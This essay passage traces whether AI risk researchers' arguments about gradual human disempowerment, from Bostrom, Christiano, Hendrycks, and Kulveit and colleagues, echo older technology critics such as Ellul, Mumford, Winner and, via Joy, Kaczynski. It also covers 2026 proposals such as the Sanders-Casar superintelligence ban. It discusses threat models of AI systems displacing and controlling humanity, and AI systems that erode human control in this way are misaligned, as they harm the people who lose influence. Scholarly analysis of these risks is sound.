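Kulveit and colleagues are more candid about competition than Illich was. They say the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it. If only some countries impose limits, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

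Their most novel suggestion is the AI delegate, a system that would faithfully represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast or too numerous for that person to follow. Ellul would have dismissed it as one more technique for mastering earlier techniques. But people could use delegates without falling behind their rivals, which was not true of Amish limits on telephones or Illich's speed limits. Its success would still depend on who trained the delegate and whether its user could tell when it was serving somebody else. As with aligned AI advisers, people would have to adopt delegates while others still needed their work.

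On aligning whole systems, Kulveit and colleagues admit they have no convincing picture of a society in which very capable AI and meaningful human influence coexist. Winner made almost the same admission in 1977, when he wrote that no living body of knowledge shows people how to build a different kind of technology for a different kind of life. Researchers have evidently not filled this gap in the nearly fifty years since.

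### Proposals from 2026

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) on artificial intelligence. In October he summarised some of its argument in a speech to AI researchers, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). The Pope said that the future of AI is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". He also criticised those who see AI only as a race to be won.

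This resembles Ellul's non-power, but the Pope did not leave it to individual conscience. He said the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). That is the right priority if competition is the main obstacle. The encyclical has some influential supporters, including Bill Gates, according to McLellan's *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (2026). But it binds no government, and the institutions it calls for do not yet exist.

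US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal ban on artificial superintelligence. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

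The bill was meant mainly to prevent catastrophes and loss of control, but its ban would also affect gradual disempowerment, which requires AI that can do nearly everything people do. The ban might not prevent disempowerment, however, because a company could replace most of its staff with a hundred specialised systems, none of which matched people across a broad range of tasks.

The bill also bans any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this punishes systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. But Collingridge's dilemma implies that every attempt to control a technology early has to do the same, so the objection is weak by itself.

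Reason's point about definitions is better. One trait the bill lists is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in their press release that existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Read literally, the bill would make it a crime to possess systems that the leading companies already have. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. That bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once and never explains.

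Competition has been the main argument against the United States acting alone. President Trump said at the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them.

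Some of the competitors say they would like a way out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. They risk little by saying this while no agreement is on offer. But several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders bill, which, as Cappelletti notes, would dramatically slow their own industry. An engineer who resigns is easily replaced, so it makes sense for her to ask for a rule that binds her employer and its rivals.

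Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both houses. It could then get hearings and perhaps a vote, but to become law it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Trump has denounced what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

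Local voters have achieved more than Congress. Sanders's separate bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress sets national rules had no cosponsors by the spring, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But in November's elections voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Like the Greenwich Village residents, these voters were deciding about something large and visible on land that their own governments controlled. A company that loses such a vote can still build in another county or country and sell the same AI to the people who voted against the data centre.

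## Did AI risk researchers inherit these arguments or rediscover them?

Kulveit and colleagues don't mention Ellul, Mumford or Winner, though most of the remedies they propose for gradual disempowerment have older counterparts. The AI risk researchers whose work they built on most directly don't mention these critics either. Judging by their citations, most of these researchers worked out the case for structural risk without the older critics. The older arguments did reach AI risk research by two routes, one through the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the other through Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

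### Whom the researchers cite

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* relies on economists, biologists and futurists. It cites Thomas Malthus on population, Ronald Coase on why companies exist, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Robin Hanson on minds that run on computers. Its closest connection to Ellul is a citation of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Huxley had recommended Ellul's book to its English translator.

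The oldest source that Critch and Russell cite in *TASRA* (2023) is "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 newspaper letter by the novelist Samuel Butler. Most of the 87 references in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) are on evolution or machine learning. Christiano's *What failure looks like* has no reference list. He wrote that none of his concerns were novel, but didn't say who had raised them before.

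Kulveit and colleagues cite a wider range of work in *Gradual Disempowerment*, including the sociologist Anthony Giddens on how people and social systems influence each other, and *The Gutenberg Galaxy*, a 1962 book on printing by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. They also cite Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism, published in an STS journal.

| Work | Ellul, Mumford or Winner | STS | Main sources |
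|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2004) | None | None | Economics, evolution, transhumanism |
| *What failure looks like* (2019) | None | None | No reference list |
| *TASRA* (2023) | None | None | Computer science, AI policy |
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) | None | None | Evolutionary biology, machine learning |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | None | A little, including Dafoe | Economics, political science, AI research |

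A missing citation doesn't rule out influence. The sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote the foreword to the English edition of Ellul's book, observed that an idea can become so familiar that people use it without knowing whose it was. That may have happened here to some extent. But people who absorb a theory this way usually keep some of its vocabulary, and these researchers use different terms. Hendrycks writes about fitness and selection, Christiano about proxies, and Kulveit and colleagues about alignment.

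They also make several of the older points but support them differently. Hendrycks warns that high-stakes tests meant to encourage learning may only encourage pupils to do well on the tests, which was Winner's complaint about the College Board. He adds that departments in large companies try to preserve themselves and make the rest of the company depend on them, much as Winner said of big technical organisations. On regulatory capture, Critch and Russell cite two recent academic works. They also cite a magazine article about acacia trees whose nectar leaves ants unable to digest ordinary sugar, a small-scale example of Mumford's bribe. Someone who knew the older books would probably have cited them for support on at least one of these points.

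The closest parallel is between Bostrom and Dafoe. In 2004 Bostrom considered a country or other local power that protected worthwhile activities even though this reduced its output. He argued that rivals that cared only about output would overtake it, so selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level". If its leaders expected this, they might give up the activities before any rival overtook it. Dafoe's 2015 theory of competition makes both points.

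Dafoe may have known Bostrom's essay by then, but both also drew on Robert Wright. Bostrom cites *Nonzero*, Wright's book on the growth of social complexity, and Dafoe quoted Wright in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Wright was a science journalist who wrote about evolution and game theory, so he drew little from Ellul's tradition.

### Dafoe and the question his department dismissed

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he became interested as an undergraduate in why history is not just the sum of what people try to achieve. One of his examples is that the German and Japanese economies returned to roughly their pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War. He began a doctorate at Cornell, in one of the leading STS departments, hoping to explain patterns like this. By his account, the department told him that he was asking about technological determinism, a straw man that nobody serious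 defended.

Dafoe did work with constructivists for a time. His list of publications includes a 2006 paper on how people keep personal archives, written with seven co-authors, including Trevor Pinch, who had helped write the bicycle study. Dafoe then moved to Berkeley, where he wrote his 2012 dissertation on reputation and war, although his interviewer suggests it was about determinism. He published on determinism in 2015 and chose *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a journal read by the people who had dismissed the question.

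He soon turned to AI. In 2016 he and Stuart Russell wrote an article defending concern about existential risk. He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was at first part of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. He joined DeepMind in 2021.

Critch and Russell cite the 2019 article on structural risk that Dafoe wrote with Zwetsloot. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's 2015 article and *Anarchy as Architect*, which he co-wrote with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel. Dafoe is therefore the clearest link between the older critics and the main works on structural AI risk.

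Little of the older argument reached *Gradual Disempowerment* through Dafoe's 2015 article. The paper cites the article for its claim about military and economic competition, which Dafoe had developed as a better explanation than the critics'. Its readers learn that competition limits people's choices, but not that Winner thought people's goals had also changed to suit their machines. Dafoe named all three critics in the 80,000 Hours interview, but that came out in February 2025, a month after the paper.

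### Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy

Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He had read Ellul's *The Technological Society* with delight because it expressed views he already held. Sean Fleming went through Kaczynski's papers for *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2022) and found that Kaczynski's manifesto combined Ellul's ideas with those of the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Ellul, who had written a book against violence, died in 1994, the year before The Washington Post printed the manifesto.

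A few paragraphs of the manifesto concern machines that can do everything better than people. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without meaning to hand over power and without the machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he expected a small elite to hold it. Since human work would be unnecessary, everyone else would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system".

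Kaczynski's argument is closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in Ellul, who expected people to remain captive parts of the system. Kaczynski saw that people might become unnecessary, and he saw the problem of who would own the machines. But he did not explain how being needed had protected people before, which is part of the later argument.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the book before it came out, and the passage troubled him before he learned that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy nevertheless admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning, and he quoted the passage at length in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a widely discussed essay that Wired published in April 2000.

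After that, there is little evidence that the idea was passed on. Neither the manifesto nor Joy's essay names Ellul, so their readers had no easy way to trace the idea back to him. Joy was also more worried about a different danger, that engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots might copy themselves out of control. The astronomer Martin Rees discussed Joy's essay in *Our Final Hour* (2003), and Bostrom cites Rees, but only as further reading on threats to human survival. Critch and Russell, Hendrycks, and Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Kaczynski, Kurzweil or Joy.

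Joy's essay also quotes Moravec, who is a likelier source of the later argument. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec argued that robotic industries in a free market would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. This is almost exactly what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. Moravec based his argument on economics and on what happened to South American marsupials after placental mammals arrived from North America. Bostrom also cites *Robot*, so the idea could have reached AI risk research without Ellul or Kaczynski.

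### Why did they not read the older critics?

The simplest explanation is that AI risk researchers came from other fields and used what they already knew. Bostrom's 2004 essay, half-written since 2001, circulated among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. When Bostrom shared it on a mailing list, Michael Wilson (2004), who hoped to hear him speak at the transhumanist event ExtroBritannia the following weekend, replied that the essay covered much of what Wilson had been trying to say.

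Since about 2014, many people in these circles have used "Moloch", after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. In an early version of implicit alignment that circulated under that name, a coffee plantation has to offer its pickers tolerable wages and conditions while it needs them, but that pressure disappears once a robot can pick the coffee. Winner had also quoted Ginsberg, though the two literatures had little else in common.

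Dafoe's case supports this explanation, since he had trained in STS and was the one who discussed the older critics, but one case is not much evidence. It also remains odd that researchers who found Malthus, Butler and McLuhan did not come across Winner, whose book has "technics-out-of-control" in its subtitle.

The state of STS helps explain that. In 2004, a technology scholar asked for recent work on whether people control technology would probably have recommended constructivist case studies and warned about determinism. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it was "a real loss" that historians of technology had since done so little work on the larger questions.

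STS scholars kept reading Winner, but they focused mostly on his question of whom a design favours and paid less attention to his earlier question of whether anyone was in control of technology at all. For example, Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, starts from his 1980 essay on the Long Island bridges, which she calls an anchoring essay in the field. She accepts that historians largely reject the story about the bridges, but still uses Winner's idea that technologies can have politics to argue that AI concentrates power.

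Neff also admits that 25 years earlier, she and her colleagues at a Columbia University research centre did not foresee that digital technologies could increase centralisation. Mumford had written about a "Central Computer" in 1970. So AI risk researchers were not the only people who had to rediscover one of his ideas, although he looked wrong for much of the time in between.

It seems more likely that AI risk researchers had not read the older books than that they knew them and found them too vague to use. Vagueness would be a reasonable objection to Ellul, but Winner set out his mechanisms in detail, and AI risk researchers don't cite him any more often than Ellul. Researchers who reject a theory also tend to say why, and apart from Dafoe, none of them did.

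The split between AI ethics and AI safety explains less than one might expect. AI ethics researchers, many of whom draw on STS, study existing harms such as biased software and surveillance. They have often accused safety researchers of distracting the public with speculation, and safety researchers have often ignored them. Dafoe described a related criticism, that people who talk about advanced AI as if it were certain to arrive discourage citizens from imagining alternatives, and scholars who hold this view are unlikely to recommend a book titled *Autonomous Technology*.

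But the dispute became bitter only around 2020, and the two sides had been in contact before that and could have exchanged ideas. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), written for a collection on the philosophy of technology, Bostrom proposed that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is a more careful version of a remark about the atomic bomb that Ellul quoted: since it was possible, it was necessary. Brundage reviewed Bostrom's best-known book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), while at a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, and listed "responsible innovation" among his keywords.

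Some researchers may also have avoided Ellul because Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, admired him. This is hard to rule out, since people seldom say that they are avoiding an author. But Kurzweil and Joy had quoted Kaczynski himself, and embarrassment about Kaczynski would not explain why nobody cites Mumford.

More importantly, AI safety researchers spent years on the problem of one powerful machine with the wrong goals. In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts that view, in which a "fanatical optimizer destroys us", with his own, in which "evolutionary forces erode us". Someone trying to control a single machine has little reason to read a sociologist of bureaucracy. The focus on a single machine helps explain why structural risk received less attention for so long. But it can't explain why, when researchers did take up the subject, Hendrycks turned to Darwin, and Kulveit and colleagues turned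 mainly to economists and political scientists.

The field's culture may help explain why the gap lasted. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community built around web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that its ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Consistent with this description, dozens of later posts link to *What failure looks like*, both on the forum where it appeared and on a closely connected one. Kulveit and colleagues also cite several blog posts and a tweet.

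Ideas spread quickly in such a community, but its members are more likely to read a recent post than a book from 1977. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community gained influence, so they did not test whether its habits kept older work out. Most academic fields, including STS, also cite their own members heavily. The researchers' training and the lack of recent work in STS probably explain most of the missing citations, and ordinary academic habits can explain much of the rest.

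### What did starting afresh cost?

The most serious loss is Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, because it reveals a problem with how Kulveit and colleagues define alignment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a system is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. Suppose a clinic replaces its doctors with AI when 80 of its 100 patients would rather see a person, so it satisfies only 20. Ten years later, the patients have become used to the AI and only 10 still want a human doctor, so the clinic satisfies 90. By this definition, the clinic has become much better aligned, although it has not changed.

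The patients may have learned that the AI is better, in which case the higher score is right, or they may have forgotten what a good doctor was like. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could change people's wants through culture, but their definition can't distinguish these cases. Winner had no reliable test either, but he made the problem central to his account. Anyone who started from his book would have found it hard to use satisfied preferences as the standard without further explanation.

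Starting afresh also meant repeating an old argument. Jedlička complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios make only superficial use of the social sciences. He says they treat society as a set of interacting systems, an approach the sociologist C. Wright Mills criticised in 1959, and pay too little attention to conflict and people's ability to act. Jedlička prefers to picture technology as an open door, an image that the historian Lynn White used in 1962 and that Dafoe had already answered.

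If Kulveit and colleagues had known how scholars attacked Ellul and Winner in the 1980s, they could have answered the charge of determinism in 2025. Critics could then have asked more useful questions, such as how much a hospital or a bank would lose by keeping its human staff. Jedlička's paper might still have been necessary, since his point about popular revolt does not depend on the word "determinism", but less of it would have repeated the earlier debate.

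AI risk researchers could also have learned from the older critics' mistakes. In 1964 Mumford announced, far too early, that automation had freed rulers from needing people who could disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2024 forecast by Critch, who gave an additional 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to its extinction. He put four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s.

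Critch's forecast is much more specific than Mumford's, which is to his credit, because people will be able to tell if he was wrong. AI can also do far more of what people do than any machine of 1964 could, so Mumford's error doesn't prove that Critch has made the same one. But it is a good reason to ask which jobs machines still can't do, and what would happen if the people in those jobs stopped working.

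### What did it gain?

The newer arguments are generally easier to test. Hendrycks says the strength of natural selection among AIs will depend on how quickly they change, how many kinds there are and how intensely their developers compete. An opponent can dispute any of these. For example, if a few companies supplied nearly all the world's AI and ran almost identical copies of it, there would be less variation for selection to act on. Ellul's argument is harder to dispute in this way because he classed every effective way of controlling technique as more technique.

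AI risk researchers also kept looking for ways to change the competition. In 2004, Bostrom suggested that a worldwide authority could tax the most productive but joyless kinds of mind and subsidise those that lived worthwhile lives. The plan is unattractive, and he admitted that such an authority might become a permanent tyranny. But he asked who would need to agree and what would keep them to the agreement. Mumford had not asked this when he told people to walk out of the technocratic prison.

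The biggest gain was the idea that people might lose their protection when nobody needs them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether AI might replace workers without creating new jobs for them. Korinek and Stiglitz thought that people could become unable to afford basic necessities and might also be too weak to defend their property. That possibility leads easily to the question of what else people would lose. A researcher who had begun with Ellul might have looked for new forms of captivity instead.

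Kaczynski is evidence against that last suggestion, since he began with Ellul and still concluded that most people would become superfluous. But his conclusion depended mostly on assuming that computer scientists would build machines that could do everything better than people, and he could not have found that assumption in Ellul. Reading the older critics would probably not have stopped anyone from seeing the danger, but it would not have helped much either.

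Rediscovery might also count in favour of the argument. Two groups who reach the same conclusion from different starting points give us some reason to trust it, which we would not have if Kulveit and colleagues had simply updated Winner. The reason is fairly weak, because both groups wrote in rich countries during rapid technical change and could draw on a tradition of worrying about machines that goes back at least to Butler. It also applies only where they agree, as on competition and on measures that displace goals. Apart from Mumford's remarks about obedience, the older critics did not think that being needed had protected people, so the rediscovery lends almost no support to that claim, on which gradual disempowerment most depends.
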